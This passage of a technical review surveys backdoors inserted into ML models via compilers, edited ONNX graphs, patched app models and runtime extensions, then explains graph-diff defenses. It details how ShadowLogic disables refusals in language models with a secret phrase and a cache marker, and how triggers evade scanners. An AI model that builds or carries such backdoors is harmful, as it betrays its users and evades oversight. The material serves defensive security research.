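The trigger also has to be rare enough that nobody sets it off by accident. Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the text pattern and found no match, as one would expect, since "and" makes up only about 3% of English text and eight of them rarely occur within 41 tokens, let alone with the right gaps. The researchers do not specify whether they searched only for "and" or for every repeated token. The second search would be more relevant, since a comma or "the" in the same pattern would also trigger the model.

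### Results

Clifford and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% for both images and text, and no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. They describe the effect on running time and resource use as negligible.

ImpNet's perfect scores are less impressive than they would be for most backdoors. It uses an exact test followed by exact arithmetic, so the trigger always produces the attacker's answer, and any lower score would have indicated a bug. A backdoor learned from poisoned data is a statistical association, which may fail on some triggered inputs and affect some clean ones. BadNets, an early attack of this kind, had an average success rate of 92.7% and an accuracy loss of 2.4% in the paper's comparison. The uncertain part was whether the insertion would work in a real compiler, and the experiment shows that it does.

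The published paper's table gives ImpNet the same scores as a backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues created by editing a model's weights, so the paper's claim that ImpNet performs perfectly "unlike previous backdoors" is not quite right. Clifford and colleagues warn that the table's figures come from papers with different models, datasets and triggers.

A simple detector needs little computation compared with the model. BERT, the language model used for text, takes at most 512 tokens at a time. A mask of 41 positions fits in 472 places in an input of that length, so the detector needs about 19,000 comparisons, while BERT performs tens of billions of multiplications. The detector's computation depends on the lengths of the input and the mask, and doesn't grow with the number of weights in the model.

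The experiments used TVM in ahead-of-time mode, and the BERT model ran on an ordinary x86 processor. The paper does not name the image classifier, but the classifier's labels are worded like those in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both models were small classifiers, even by 2022 standards. They read an input once and return a label, which makes it easy to substitute a different label.

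### Graph IR or operator IR

A compiler can add the backdoor at more than one level. Clifford and colleagues built versions at graph IR and operator IR, but only the graph IR version worked.

| | Graph IR version | Operator IR version |
|---|---|---|
| Change to TVM | an edit to the top-level function that builds a model | a new optimization pass |
| How the attacker's answer replaces the true one | multiplication and addition | a second thread overwrites the output |
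| What the attacker must control | the part of the compiler that handles the whole graph | possibly only the backend for one kind of chip |
| Outcome | worked on images and text | failed, because TVM did not run the threads in parallel |

Graph IR is the simpler place to add the subgraph. TVM's build function receives the whole graph before lowering, so a modified version can connect the detector to the model's input and put the choice between the two answers just before the output. It then passes the enlarged graph to the rest of the compiler, which needs no changes. Later passes optimize the new nodes together with the old ones, and in the same way. For example, TVM fused five of the detector's operations into one compiled function.

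This does not suit an attacker who has contributed only a backend for a new chip. TVM lowers the model to operator IR before such a backend runs, so the attacker has to insert the subgraph there. Clifford and colleagues did this with a separate, undisguised pass. They suggest that a real attacker might hide the code inside an existing pass.

Operator IR also allows a different design, because it can describe threads that run in parallel. One thread runs the original model and writes its answer to the output buffer, the memory from which the application reads the result. A second thread checks the input for the trigger. If the trigger is present, the second thread waits for the first to finish, then overwrites the model's answer with the attacker's. Otherwise, it stops without writing anything.

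In this design, the replacement depends on which thread writes last, and no multiplication or addition combines the two answers. Clifford and colleagues expect this to make the backdoor very difficult to find by static analysis, which examines a program without running it.

The 2022 version of the paper proposes delaying the second thread by making it run the main model twice. That would roughly double the response time on triggered inputs, which a careful user might notice. In the published version by Clifford and colleagues, the second thread waits for the first to finish, which should add much less time.

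Neither form worked in practice. Clifford and colleagues planned to start both threads with a parallel loop, but TVM's ahead-of-time code generator turned parallel loops into serial ones. They regard this as a missing feature of TVM at the time and see no reason in principle why the method should fail. Still, they did not demonstrate a working insertion at operator IR, the level a malicious backend would need. An attacker could presumably use the same test and arithmetic there without a second thread, but Clifford and colleagues do not report trying this.

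### Has anyone done this to a large language model?

As of late 2026, no published work seems to have repeated the experiment on a large language model, using a malicious compiler to add a hidden subgraph, though several studies have come close.

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) describes the attack closest in effect. The researchers added a hidden subgraph to two language models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, by editing the exported ONNX graphs directly, without using a compiler. When a secret phrase appears in the prompt, the backdoor turns off the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

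To do this, they ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through each model and recorded the output of every layer. For each layer, they averaged the outputs for each set of prompts and calculated the difference between the two averages. They took the difference from the layer where it was largest and scaled it to an adjustable length. They added the result, which they call an uncensoring vector, to the graph as a constant. When the phrase is present, added operations use this vector to calculate a correction at certain points in the model and subtract it from the normal values there.

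Language models also pose a problem that did not arise with ImpNet, because they produce an answer one token at a time and run the graph again for each new token. On later runs, the input may contain only the latest token, so a detector that checks the input would no longer find the phrase. Schulz and colleagues solve this by writing a random marker into the key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results about earlier tokens. Each later run checks for the marker and keeps the backdoor active. The added operations also replace the phrase with blank space so it does not affect the answer.

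On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Each response took about 1.2% longer. These success rates are lower than ImpNet's because ImpNet only has to replace a label with a fixed alternative, whereas *ShadowLogic* has to change the model's behaviour and rely on the model to write the harmful answer.

A malicious compiler has enough access to the graph to make the same edits. The main obstacle is the vector, which has to come from the particular model under attack. The compiler would have to either calculate the vector during compilation, by running the model on hundreds of prompts, or recognise a popular model and use a built-in vector prepared in advance. The second option resembles Thompson's attack on the login command. A backdoor that only makes the model produce a fixed phrase would avoid this problem. Schulz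 and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of one in Phi-3 mini, also made by editing the graph.

The malicious ONNX Runtime extension of Rahaman and colleagues is closer to ImpNet in method. It is a graph optimizer, which has the same role as a compiler pass, and it can insert exact comparisons and very small neural networks into the graph that the runtime executes. A small network could recognise a kind of input that no simple comparison could define, such as a particular group of people. But their two main attacks act during training. One strengthens a backdoor created by poisoned images, and the other leaks the settings used to train language models. Neither adds a trigger and a substitute answer to a finished language model.

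In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven large language models through optimization steps that include compilation. They changed the models' weights, not the compiler, so their backdoor depends on the small rounding differences that ordinary optimization produces, and the compiled graph contains no hidden subgraph.

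## How else can hidden behaviour enter after a model has been checked?

An attacker without access to the compiler can still change what a deployed model does. They can edit the exported graph before compilation or patch the compiled file afterwards. They can also publish a model that passes its owner's checks but turns malicious when an honest compiler rearranges its arithmetic, or supply an extension that interferes while the model trains or runs. Researchers have demonstrated all four attacks. The first two usually add operations to the graph, as Clifford and colleagues' tampered compiler does, but the other two can leave the graph looking as it should.

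### Editing an exported graph

An ONNX file lists a model's nodes, constants and connections, and ordinary Python libraries can add to that list. Schulz and colleagues point out that the format has no built-in check to reveal such edits. Anyone who can replace the file can therefore add a backdoor without the training data, the training code or a compiler.

The security company HiddenLayer introduced the ShadowLogic technique in 2024 with edits to three well-known models. In ResNet, an image classifier, the added nodes test for bright red pixels. If there are any, the nodes add a large number to the score for "tench", a kind of fish, so that it becomes the highest score. The company tested the edited ResNet on eleven photographs of dogs, tools and other subjects. The model labelled all eleven correctly without a red square in the corner, and labelled them all "tench" with one.

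The company's other triggers worked on unaltered images. A second edited ResNet changed every "German shepherd" classification to "pomeranian", so the trigger was the model's own output. In an edited version of YOLO, which detects objects in video, the trigger was a person and a cup in the same scene. The model then stopped reporting the person, so someone could avoid detection by holding a cup.

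These demonstrations used only a few inputs. The 2025 paper by Schulz and colleagues tested the technique more thoroughly, with success rates above 60% on Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. To get these results, the researchers added a constant, a matrix multiplication and a subtraction at two points in every transformer layer, then rerouted the connections so that later nodes used the new result. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, so this adds about 168 nodes, not counting the ones that check for the phrase.

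The paper is inconsistent about how it hides the condition that turns these nodes on. The introduction describes a matrix multiplication that replaces the usual "if" operation, but the method section wraps the added nodes in ONNX's If nodes. Replacing the "if" might fool someone looking for suspicious types of node, but comparing the edited file with the original would still reveal the extra nodes and constants. A check of the weights alone would pass, because the original weights do not change.

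HiddenLayer claims that ShadowLogic backdoors survive both fine-tuning and conversion to other formats. Its evidence comes from a paper by Ring and Divyanshu (2025). *Persistent Backdoors* used a small network that detects whether a photograph contains a person. A red square in the corner of the photograph makes the backdoored version output "no".

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Success rate of the red square |
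|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Backdoor in the graph | 76.8% | 100% |
| The same after fine-tuning on clean data | 77.4% | 100% |
| Backdoor from mislabelled training images | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| The same after fine-tuning on clean data | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor created with mislabelled images. Its success rate fell to 35.7%, slightly below the figure for a model with no backdoor, though Ring and Divyanshu write only that fine-tuning more than halved the rate. The backdoor in the graph still had a 100% success rate after fine-tuning, just as the one that Langford and colleagues tested survived a complete reset of the weights.

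The evidence that backdoors survive conversion is less relevant to an edited ONNX file. Ring and Divyanshu had ChatGPT write the backdoor into the model's PyTorch code, then exported the model to ONNX and converted it to TensorRT. This shows that the tools preserve malicious operations already in the source. If an attacker edits only the ONNX file, and the owner later fine-tunes the original PyTorch model and exports it again, the new file will not contain the edit.

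HiddenLayer has not reported a fine-tuning test on the language models either. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge this for Phi-3 and Llama, and say the backdoors could plausibly persist. The phrase detector would probably survive fine-tuning, but the vector that turns off refusals comes from the original weights and might work less well once those change. HiddenLayer sells a scanner for such backdoors, so it benefits if customers believe they are hard to remove.

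The company's latest version targets language models that use outside tools. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) edited the ONNX graph of Microsoft's Phi-4 so that web pages the model requests through a tool are fetched through the attacker's server. The server records each request and passes it on, and the user gets the expected page. An ordinary tool call triggers the attack, so the attacker never has to send the model anything. Divyanshu demonstrates the attack but gives no success rate, and repeats the claim of persistence without a new test.

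### Patching a compiled model

*DeepPayload* (2021) is an earlier attack of the same type on models in mobile apps. An attacker can extract the compiled model from an app. The researchers reverse-engineered such models and added a branch made up of a trigger detector and several other operators.

*DeepPayload* tested five models on real-world samples from 30 users. The trigger worked 93.5% of the time. The branch added less than 2 milliseconds to the running time and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4%. ImpNet's perfect scores came from an exact test, which works only if the trigger reaches the model intact. *DeepPayload*'s detector had to handle real-world variation, so it probably missed some triggers and raised some false alarms. Childress and colleagues warn that sophisticated malicious subgraphs can slightly bias a model's outputs even when there is no trigger.

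*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) criticises this approach because the added branch is too easy to see, and describes a newer attack on phone models. The attacker uses the exposed file to rebuild an equivalent, trainable model, then trains the backdoor into the weights without changing the structure. Counting the nodes would no longer reveal the attack, but comparing the weights with the developer's own copy would.

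### An honest compiler and a crafted model

Chen and colleagues removed even that difference. In their attack, DcL-BD ("deep learning compiler backdoor"), the attacker publishes the model. A victim downloads it, tests it and scans it for backdoors, but finds nothing wrong because the trigger has no effect yet. The trigger starts working once the victim compiles the model with an official, unmodified compiler.

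The attack exploits the tiny rounding differences that appear when a compiler reorders arithmetic. The one-line model from the first section shows how these can matter. At x = 2, its source program gives 0.40000001 and the compiled program gives 0.40000004. Suppose the attacker adds one more layer, which the compiler leaves as it is. This layer subtracts 0.40000001, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 2²⁵, or about 34 million:

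source: 2²⁵ × max(0, 0.40000001 − 0.40000001) = 0

compiled: 2²⁵ × max(0, 0.40000004 − 0.40000001) = 1

The second result is exactly 1 because the two values are neighbours in the 32-bit format, 2⁻²⁵ apart. Later layers can easily turn a 0 and a 1 into different labels. If all clean inputs give values well below 0.4, the new layer outputs 0 for them in both versions, and both versions behave normally on those inputs.

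Strictly speaking, ReLU can't enlarge the difference between the two values, though Chen and colleagues write that activation layers such as ReLU amplify it. In the example, subtraction removes the large part that the values share, ReLU sets everything below the threshold to zero, and multiplication enlarges what remains. In a real network, the layers after the activation must be trained to enlarge it.

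To build such a model, the researchers split a network at its first activation layer and work in three steps:

1. *Find a trigger.* They adjust a small patch until images that contain it push the outputs of the first part above anything that clean training images produce.
2. *Set the threshold.* They run clean and triggered images through the first part, both before and after compilation. For each channel of the output, they search for a number that the compiled model exceeds on triggered images, while the other three combinations stay below it. They first require 95% of the values to fall on the correct side, and relax this in steps of five percentage points if no number qualifies. They then subtract the number, which they call the guard bias, just before the activation.
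3. *Train the rest.* They fine-tune the second part to give the attacker's label when a triggered image has gone through the compiled first part, and the correct label in the other three cases.

The compiled model lacks the functions needed for training, so the researchers feed the outputs of its first part into the uncompiled second part and train that instead. This works because the compiled and uncompiled versions of the second part behave almost identically on the same input.

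All three steps are necessary. When the researchers left out the guard bias, the trigger worked about 66% of the time both before and after compilation, which made it an ordinary backdoor that a scan of the downloaded model might find. Without the final training, accuracy on clean images fell to 38% and the trigger had no effect.

Tests of the full attack covered six image classifiers, three compilers (torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime) and two kinds of hardware (CPU and GPU). Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance. Afterwards, it succeeded 100% of the time in 20 of the 36 combinations and at least 96.6% of the time in the others, so the abstract's "100%" is rounded up. On images without the trigger, the original and compiled models chose the same label at least 99.9% of the time.

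The crafted models were up to three percentage points less accurate than normally trained ones. A victim would be unlikely to notice, since they have no normally trained version to compare against.

Four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the crafted models about the same scores as clean ones, though they were much better at detecting a conventional backdoor. They examined the crafted models before compilation, when the trigger did not yet work, so this is not really a failure of the detectors. The result does not show whether they would detect the backdoor in the compiled models.

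It helps the attacker to know which compiler the victim will use. In the most selective version, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with torch.compile on a GPU and about 11% of the time, close to chance, in the other five settings. Some models carried over to other settings, including one prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU, which had a success rate of 100% in all six. The method also worked with two other compilers, TensorRT and the MLIR-based IREE, and reached 99% on the text models BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues later extended the idea to large language models.

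Fine-tuning weakens this backdoor, unlike one made of fixed operations. On three of the classifiers, its success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with chance rates of about 10%, 10% and 1%.

Comparing the source model with the compiled artifact does not reveal the attack, because the guard bias and the retrained weights were already in the source model when the victim checked it, and the compiler makes only its usual changes.

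### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also examined whether compilation changes the answers of models that nobody designed to behave differently once compiled. They took 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, including one with more than 220 million downloads, and compiled them with torch.compile on a GPU.

The researchers expected ordinary photographs to reveal little, because rounding can change a label only when the top two scores are almost equal. They therefore altered each of 100 photographs until the model's top two scores nearly tied. If the original and compiled models then chose different labels, the researchers replaced the least important pixels with random values, continuing as long as at least 80% of the resulting images still produced a disagreement. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and found one for 31 of the 100 models.

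These triggers are large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of the image if it had the usual 224 by 224 pixels. It is surprising that a near tie could persist through so much random change, since altering half of an image normally changes a model's scores much more than rounding does.

The result shows that non-malicious compilation can change a popular model's decisions. A test on 100 ordinary images had not revealed this. The problem remained after fine-tuning in the three small classifiers that the researchers checked, where 88 to 126 of every 1,000 inputs still yielded a trigger.

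The result does not show that anyone tampered with the 31 models or their compiler. "Backdoor" is a misleading word for the finding, because the search looked for any disagreement between the compiled and uncompiled models, not for a label chosen by an attacker. Someone who wanted to exploit one of these triggers would have to control much of the image, and the uncompiled model was close to undecided on such images anyway. The result also does not show that the other 69 models are free of triggers, because the search covered only one compiler and one type of hardware and could have missed some triggers.

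### A malicious runtime extension

AiSPY, the malicious extension that Rahaman and colleagues described in July 2026, is a family of attacks that leave different traces. In one example, a clean ResNet-18 graph and one from an attacked training run both have 49 nodes with the same connections, 42 stored constants of the same shapes and a file size of 42.65 megabytes.

The attack behind this pair changes labels during training. The researchers sorted the images of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image dataset, into 40 groups of similar images and picked one as the target. While the model trained in ONNX Runtime, the attack gave images from that group a wrong label in memory. The finished model misclassified 69% of the target images, while its overall accuracy fell only from 67.8% to 66.1%. This experiment trained only the final layer. In the paper's ordinary training runs, the same kind of attack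 succeeded at least 95% of the time.

The graphs match because the attack affects only what the model learns, changing the values of the final layer's weights. Ordinary data poisoning would also leave the structure unchanged, so the match is less remarkable than it first appears. The attack happens earlier than the others in this section, so the source model that developers export already contains the bad weights. Checking their data and code would not reveal it. They could retrain the model on a clean system and compare the results, but weights usually differ between training runs even without an attack.

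AiSPY's main backdoor attack also changes the model's weights. The attacker adds a faint noise pattern to a poisoned training image, and the extension detects the pattern. The extension then removes the noise, puts the image into the next 200 batches of training data and makes the image's effect on the weights five times as strong. With a single poisoned image, the attack raised the success rate of a simple visible trigger from 0.3% to 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.1% to 92.9% on ImageNet.

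A third attack hides the settings of a training run in the weights of a language model, so that a rival can copy them. It spreads each hidden bit over 1,024 weights, with almost no effect on the model's performance. Rahaman and colleagues contradict themselves by writing that the attack adds a seven-node decoder to the exported model, but also that the model has "zero structural overhead". If the decoder is in the exported file, comparing its graph with the original would reveal seven extra nodes.

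The attack most like a hidden subgraph acts only when the finished model runs. A small detector checks each input for a visible patch, and if it finds one, a TensorRT plugin adds a fixed amount to the score for the attacker's label. The attack succeeded 94.3% of the time on ResNet-18. The detector and the override do the same job as ImpNet's added operations, but they are in the runtime, so the stored graph and weights are unchanged and a checksum of the model file would pass. Rahaman and colleagues note that an audit of the plugin files and the compiled engine could still find the attack.

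In another demonstration, the extension replaces the code behind a normal operation. The researchers built a block of a BERT-style language model in which one normalization node has the expected name, type and attributes but runs a different kernel. The kernel calculates the correct result, so the model's answers don't change, but it also copies the model's internal values, 384 kilobytes at a time, to the computer's main memory. Something else would still have to send the data off the machine. When TensorRT optimized the block, it merged the genuine normalization node into a larger kernel but could not merge the malicious one. The researchers present this as proof that the attack survives optimization, but a node left separate when it should have been merged could also help reveal the attack.

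Five malware scanners raised no alarm about AiSPY's program files. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this is mostly because none of the public detection rules they used describes this kind of attack. They also trained a detector on summaries of each layer's activity and timing, but its accuracy was 48%, no better than guessing.

### What each route leaves in the graph

The table compares each deployed model with the one its developers or users checked, leaving out the changes an honest compiler makes. For the two attacks during training, it compares the deployed model with one from a clean training run.

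| Route | Operations added? | Original constants changed? | Location of the malicious part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited ONNX graph (ShadowLogic) | yes | no, but the edit adds new ones | extra nodes and constants |
| Patched phone model (*DeepPayload*) | yes | not necessary, since the new branch does the work | an extra branch |
| Retrained phone model (the 2025 Android attack) | no | yes | the weights |
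| Crafted model and honest compiler (DcL-BD) | neither | neither | weights that were already in the source model |
| AiSPY, changed labels during training | no | yes | weights of the final layer |
| AiSPY, amplified poisoning during training | no | yes | the weights |
| AiSPY, TensorRT plugin | neither | neither | the runtime |
| AiSPY, disguised operation | neither | neither | the kernel behind a normal-looking node |

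## How does a graph diff work?

In their survey, Childress and colleagues propose that defenders look for hidden subgraphs by comparing the compiled artifact with a trusted reference graph of the model. In their diagram, a compromised compiler adds a subgraph to the artifact, and a later "graph-diff" step finds it. They recommend that developers keep an accurate specification of each architecture to serve as the reference.

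Childress and colleagues do not explain how to match the two graphs in the diagram, and they do not try the comparison on a tampered model or measure how often it raises a false alarm. A table later in the survey describes static graph checks as "blind" to operations that a compiler inserts. This seems to refer to checks on the exported model before compilation; otherwise, it contradicts the diagram. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) also advises developers to check the compiled graph after the compiler has finished all its optimizations.

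### From two files to a list of differences

Neither work gives an algorithm, but standard methods for comparing programs suggest six steps:

1. *Fix the reference.* The defender exports the source model with tools they trust and stores the graph where the suspect software cannot change it.
2. *Extract the artifact's graph.* If the artifact ships as machine code, the defender has to reconstruct the graph first.
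3. *Normalize both graphs.* The defender removes differences that have no effect on the model's function. They replace node names with standard ones, put the two inputs of each addition in a fixed order, convert tensors to one memory layout and compute any arithmetic that involves only constants.
4. *Match nodes.* Two nodes match if they have the same operation, the same attributes (settings such as the step size of a convolution) and matching inputs.
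5. *Extend the match along the edges.* Each new match may allow the nodes that follow it to match too.
6. *Report the remainder.* This includes unmatched nodes, edges and constants in either graph, and any output that now comes from a different node.

The second step can fail if the defender extracts the wrong graph. For example, a tampered compiler could store a clean graph as XLA's debugging copy and run something else. The extracted graph must also include operations without parameters. Langford and colleagues warn that torchviz, a tool that draws PyTorch models, shows only components with parameters, so most of their backdoors do not appear in its drawings.

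Outputs matter in the last step because an attacker may keep every original node but take the final answer from an added node, as Clifford and colleagues' compiler did.

### Bottom-up hashing

The defender can do most of the matching in a single sweep with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Different data almost never produce the same fingerprint. Each node v gets the fingerprint

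h(v) = H(operation, attributes, h(u₁), …, h(uₖ))

where H is the hash function and u₁, …, uₖ are the nodes that feed v, in order. A model input gets its fingerprint from its position, type and shape, and a constant from its type, shape and values. A computation graph normally has no cycles, so the defender can always deal with a node's inputs before the node itself. They compute each fingerprint once, and the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

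If two nodes have the same fingerprint, their inputs must have the same fingerprints too, and so on back to the start of the model. Comparing two short numbers therefore confirms that everything upstream is identical. The method also works when a compiler duplicates an operation or merges duplicates, because both copies have the same fingerprint. For operations such as addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, the defender sorts the inputs' fingerprints before hashing them.

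The weakness of this method is that one change affects everything after it. If a compiler alters only a constant in the first layer, all the nodes that depend on that constant get new fingerprints. A second sweep, from the output backwards, can match the unchanged part after the alteration.

Tools that compare source code have a similar problem. *Evaluating Stable Tree Differencing with Gumtree and HyperDiff* explains that GumTree, which compares programs as syntax trees, first finds subtrees that match exactly, then works upwards from the leaves to match more of the remaining nodes.

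Hashing is also too sensitive to rounding. In the running example, a compiler that computes 0.3 − 0.1 in 32-bit arithmetic stores 0.20000002. A defender's tool that uses 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result to 32 bits gets 0.2, which has a completely different fingerprint. The defender can avoid this by leaving constant values out of the fingerprint and comparing them separately, with a small tolerance.

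### Why the general problem is hard and this one is easier

Comparing arbitrary graphs is much harder. Deciding whether one graph contains a copy of another, the subgraph isomorphism problem, is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Another approach is to calculate the graph edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and changes that turn one graph into the other. That problem is NP-hard, so it is no easier in general. The ResNet-18 graphs in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment have 49 nodes each. If nothing distinguished one node from another, a program could pair up the nodes of two such graphs in 49! ways, or about 6 × 10⁶².

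In a neural network, nearly all of these pairings are impossible. A convolution can match only another convolution, and the inputs of a subtraction have a fixed order. Trained weights help even more, because two layers almost never contain the same numbers, so a weight tensor usually identifies its place in the model. The matching can start from the model's inputs and outputs, which are fixed.

A defender does not need to find the smallest possible set of differences, which can still be hard when a compiler has rewritten much of the graph. As long as every match is correct, a cruder method reports the malicious nodes along with some harmless ones, which take the defender extra time to check.

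### The running example

The source model, ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0, has five operations, and the untampered build, 0.1x + 0.2, has two. The tampered build has those two plus six more.

All three graphs begin by multiplying x by 0.1, so the multiplication node has the same fingerprint in each. The source then adds 0.3, while both builds add 0.2, and no later operation matches. A plain diff therefore flags the honest build as well as the tampered one.

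The defender can improve the comparison by first simplifying the reference with their own software rather than the suspect compiler. They replace √1.0 with 1, remove the division by 1 and combine + 0.3 − 0.1 into + 0.2. The reference is now 0.1x + 0.2, and the honest build matches it completely, allowing for rounding.

| Result of the comparison | Honest build | Tampered build |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diff: source operations without a match | 4 | 4 |
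| Plain diff: compiled operations without a match | 1 | 7 |
| Plain diff: new constant values | 0.2 | 0.2, 7 and 9 |
| Normalized diff: compiled operations without a match | 0 | 6 |
| Normalized diff: new constant values | none | 1, 7 and 9 |

The plain diff misses one of the attacker's constants, the 1 in the tampered build's calculation of 1 − t. The source already contains a 1.0 under its square root, so a search for new values doesn't flag it. Normalization removes the square root and its 1.0, so the attacker's 1 then shows up as new.

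This example needs only three simple rewrites. *DiTOX* (2025), a paper on faults in a tool that optimizes ONNX models, notes that TVM and MLIR also use more aggressive rewrites, such as reduced-precision arithmetic. A defender's normalizer has to account for every rewrite the compiler uses, and whoever writes the normalizer needs a way to prove each one legitimate.

### Which leftovers to examine first

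Six unmatched operations are easy to check by hand, but a large model might leave hundreds, most of them harmless. The defender should start with those that read the model's raw input. In the honest build, the input x goes only to the first multiplication, but in the tampered build it also goes to a comparison with 7.

Langford and colleagues explain that a trigger detector independent of the weights needs data whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, such as the raw input, the final output or the output of a layer that training never changes. Only a few parts of a typical network handle such data, so they are a good place to look, and the defender can trace the data through them.

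Unmatched operations that form a second path from input to output also deserve early attention. In the tampered build, x passes through the comparison, the cast, the multiplication by 9 and the final addition, none of which has a match in the reference. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) includes a link between input and output among the main principles for building such backdoors. A defender can find the path quickly by searching forward from the input through unmatched nodes only. The developers' own skip connections also create extra paths, but they match because they are in the reference.

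The names of the operations are less informative. An attacker who wants to avoid an obvious comparison can replace "x equals 7" with

t = 1 − sign(|x − 7|)

which is also 1 when x is 7 and 0 otherwise. Langford and colleagues built their detectors in this way from NAND gates, simple logical functions that can be combined to make any yes-or-no test. One version is sign((1 − a) + (1 − b)), which gives 0 if a and b are both 1, and 1 if either is 0. With four basic operations per gate, their search found 1,067 exact constructions. A list of forbidden operations could not cover them all, but in a diff they would all appear as additions.

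These rules only rank the unmatched parts of the graph, and a low-ranked part can still be malicious. HiddenLayer's edit that turned "German shepherd" into "pomeranian" used the model's own output as its trigger, so it needed no new connection to the input. The ShadowLogic edits to language models rejoin the network in its middle layers, so their extra path does not run straight to the output.

### Comparing after every pass

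A compiler changes the graph in a series of passes, each with a limited job. If the defender can save the graph after each pass, they can compare consecutive versions and have far fewer differences to explain each time.

Suppose a compiler simplifies the running example in three passes. It replaces √1.0 with 1, then removes the division, then combines the two remaining constants. The number of operations falls from 5 to 4, then 3, then 2. If an attacker has hidden the insertion code in the last pass, that pass instead raises the number from 3 to 8. The added operations include a comparison, which isn't needed to combine constants, so the defender knows that something is wrong and which pass to investigate.

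Several tools make this kind of comparison possible. OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* describes hlo-opt, which can run a chosen XLA pass by itself on a graph to help developers find the cause of a failure. *optdiff* (rumi, 2025) is a command-line program that shows what each optimization pass changed in LLVM's intermediate representation.

Comparing only neighbouring passes would miss ImpNet, however, because its subgraph was already in the graph before the first ordinary pass ran. The defender must therefore also compare the first saved graph with the reference. They must compare the last saved graph with the artifact too, because the suspect compiler writes the saved graphs and could leave the subgraph out of them.

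### Existing tools

Several programs compare models or compiler output, but their developers made them for debugging, not security checks. They help find accidental differences between versions that should be much the same.

An XLA option saves the graph as it was before optimization, and hlo-opt can print it at later stages. OpenXLA's list of tools does not include a program that matches two graphs. One of the listed tools, run_hlo_module, compares a compiled program's results with those of a simple reference interpreter, but this tests the program's outputs on particular inputs, not its structure.

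Google's *llo dump diff* is a test for developers who tidy up a compiler's code without intending to change what it produces. It saves the low-level code that the compiler generates for a set of examples, then compares it with what the edited compiler generates. A defender could compare the output of a trusted copy and a suspect copy of the same compiler in the same way. Both copies would make the same legitimate optimizations, so these would not show up as differences. The difficulty is getting a trusted copy and making it produce identical output under the same conditions.

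PyTorch has several tools for comparing graphs. A copy of its source code on Hugging Face includes a `compare_graphs` function and a matcher that looks for one graph inside another. Android's graph matcher, a copy of another PyTorch file, helps match a model with its quantized version, which stores numbers at lower precision. It uses sets of related operations so that a normal layer can match its quantized counterpart. This flexibility reduces false alarms, but it would be dangerous if an attacker could replace an operation with a malicious one from the same set.

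Another PyTorch tool exports a model separately for several sets of inputs and checks that the resulting graphs agree. This can reveal an export that is valid only for some inputs, but not an exporter that adds the same malicious nodes every time, since all the graphs would contain them.

onnx_diagnostic compares ONNX models by turning each one into a list of constants, inputs, operations and outputs. It then aligns the two lists so that their total difference is as small as possible. This is much easier than aligning general graphs, and takes time roughly proportional to the product of the lists' lengths.

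The tool's example compares a small image model before and after optimization. The lists have 20 and 19 entries. The only real change is that the optimizer merged a convolution with the ReLU after it, and everything else lines up. Even so, the total distance is 1,198.

A smaller package, diffonnx, compares nodes, edges and constants, and calculates similarity scores between 0 and 1. PyPI's *Diff your ONNXs* advises against simplifying the models first, because simplification can rename or remove nodes and make them harder to trace. That is sensible for debugging, but a security check has to remove legitimate differences before the rest can be interpreted. For security, the list of unmatched nodes is also more useful than the score, because adding ten operations to a model with thousands might barely change the score.

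At a lower level, llvm-diff compares two programs in LLVM's intermediate representation. It ignores the names of local values and the order of global ones. Within each function, it starts at the first basic block, which is a run of instructions without a branch in the middle. It continues to the next blocks only if the instructions that end the current ones seem to match. According to LLVM, a change in control flow can therefore stop the tool from detecting later changes. The tool also does not report many important differences, such as changes in function attributes, but it can report huge differences when a compiler has only combined memory reads.

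### What a reference adds

Langford and colleagues tested how well people could find backdoors without a reference. They recruited five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates from a computer science department. Participants first saw pairs of models as Python code, had one minute to read each, and chose the one they preferred. When one model in a pair had a backdoor, participants chose that model a third of the time.

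The researchers then warned the participants about backdoors and gave them two minutes to examine each of several models. Participants found the malicious part in 37% of the 30 reviews of models with backdoors. This is a share of reviews, and most of the reviewers were students, so Childress and colleagues are wrong to describe it as the share of "professional reviewers" who noticed.

Participants found the backdoor in four of five reviews of EfficientNetV2 but only one of eight reviews of GoogLeNet. They also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 reviews of clean models. They most often suspected ordinary code that downloads trained weights. Langford and colleagues describe the study as anecdotal because it was small, and two minutes is far less than a serious audit would take.

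A trusted reference would have made the task much easier. Participants had no clean copy of the model, so they had to judge whether each unusual piece of code belonged there. Langford and colleagues point out that part of YOLOv5, a legitimate object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor. That part would match a trusted reference, so the reviewer could ignore it.

Having two versions of a model is not enough if nobody knows which one to trust. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) gave 14 practitioners, mostly PhD students, clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models that process images and text. The participants did not know which versions were clean. In the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version of each model. After a warning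 and five more minutes, one participant found one of the two backdoors.

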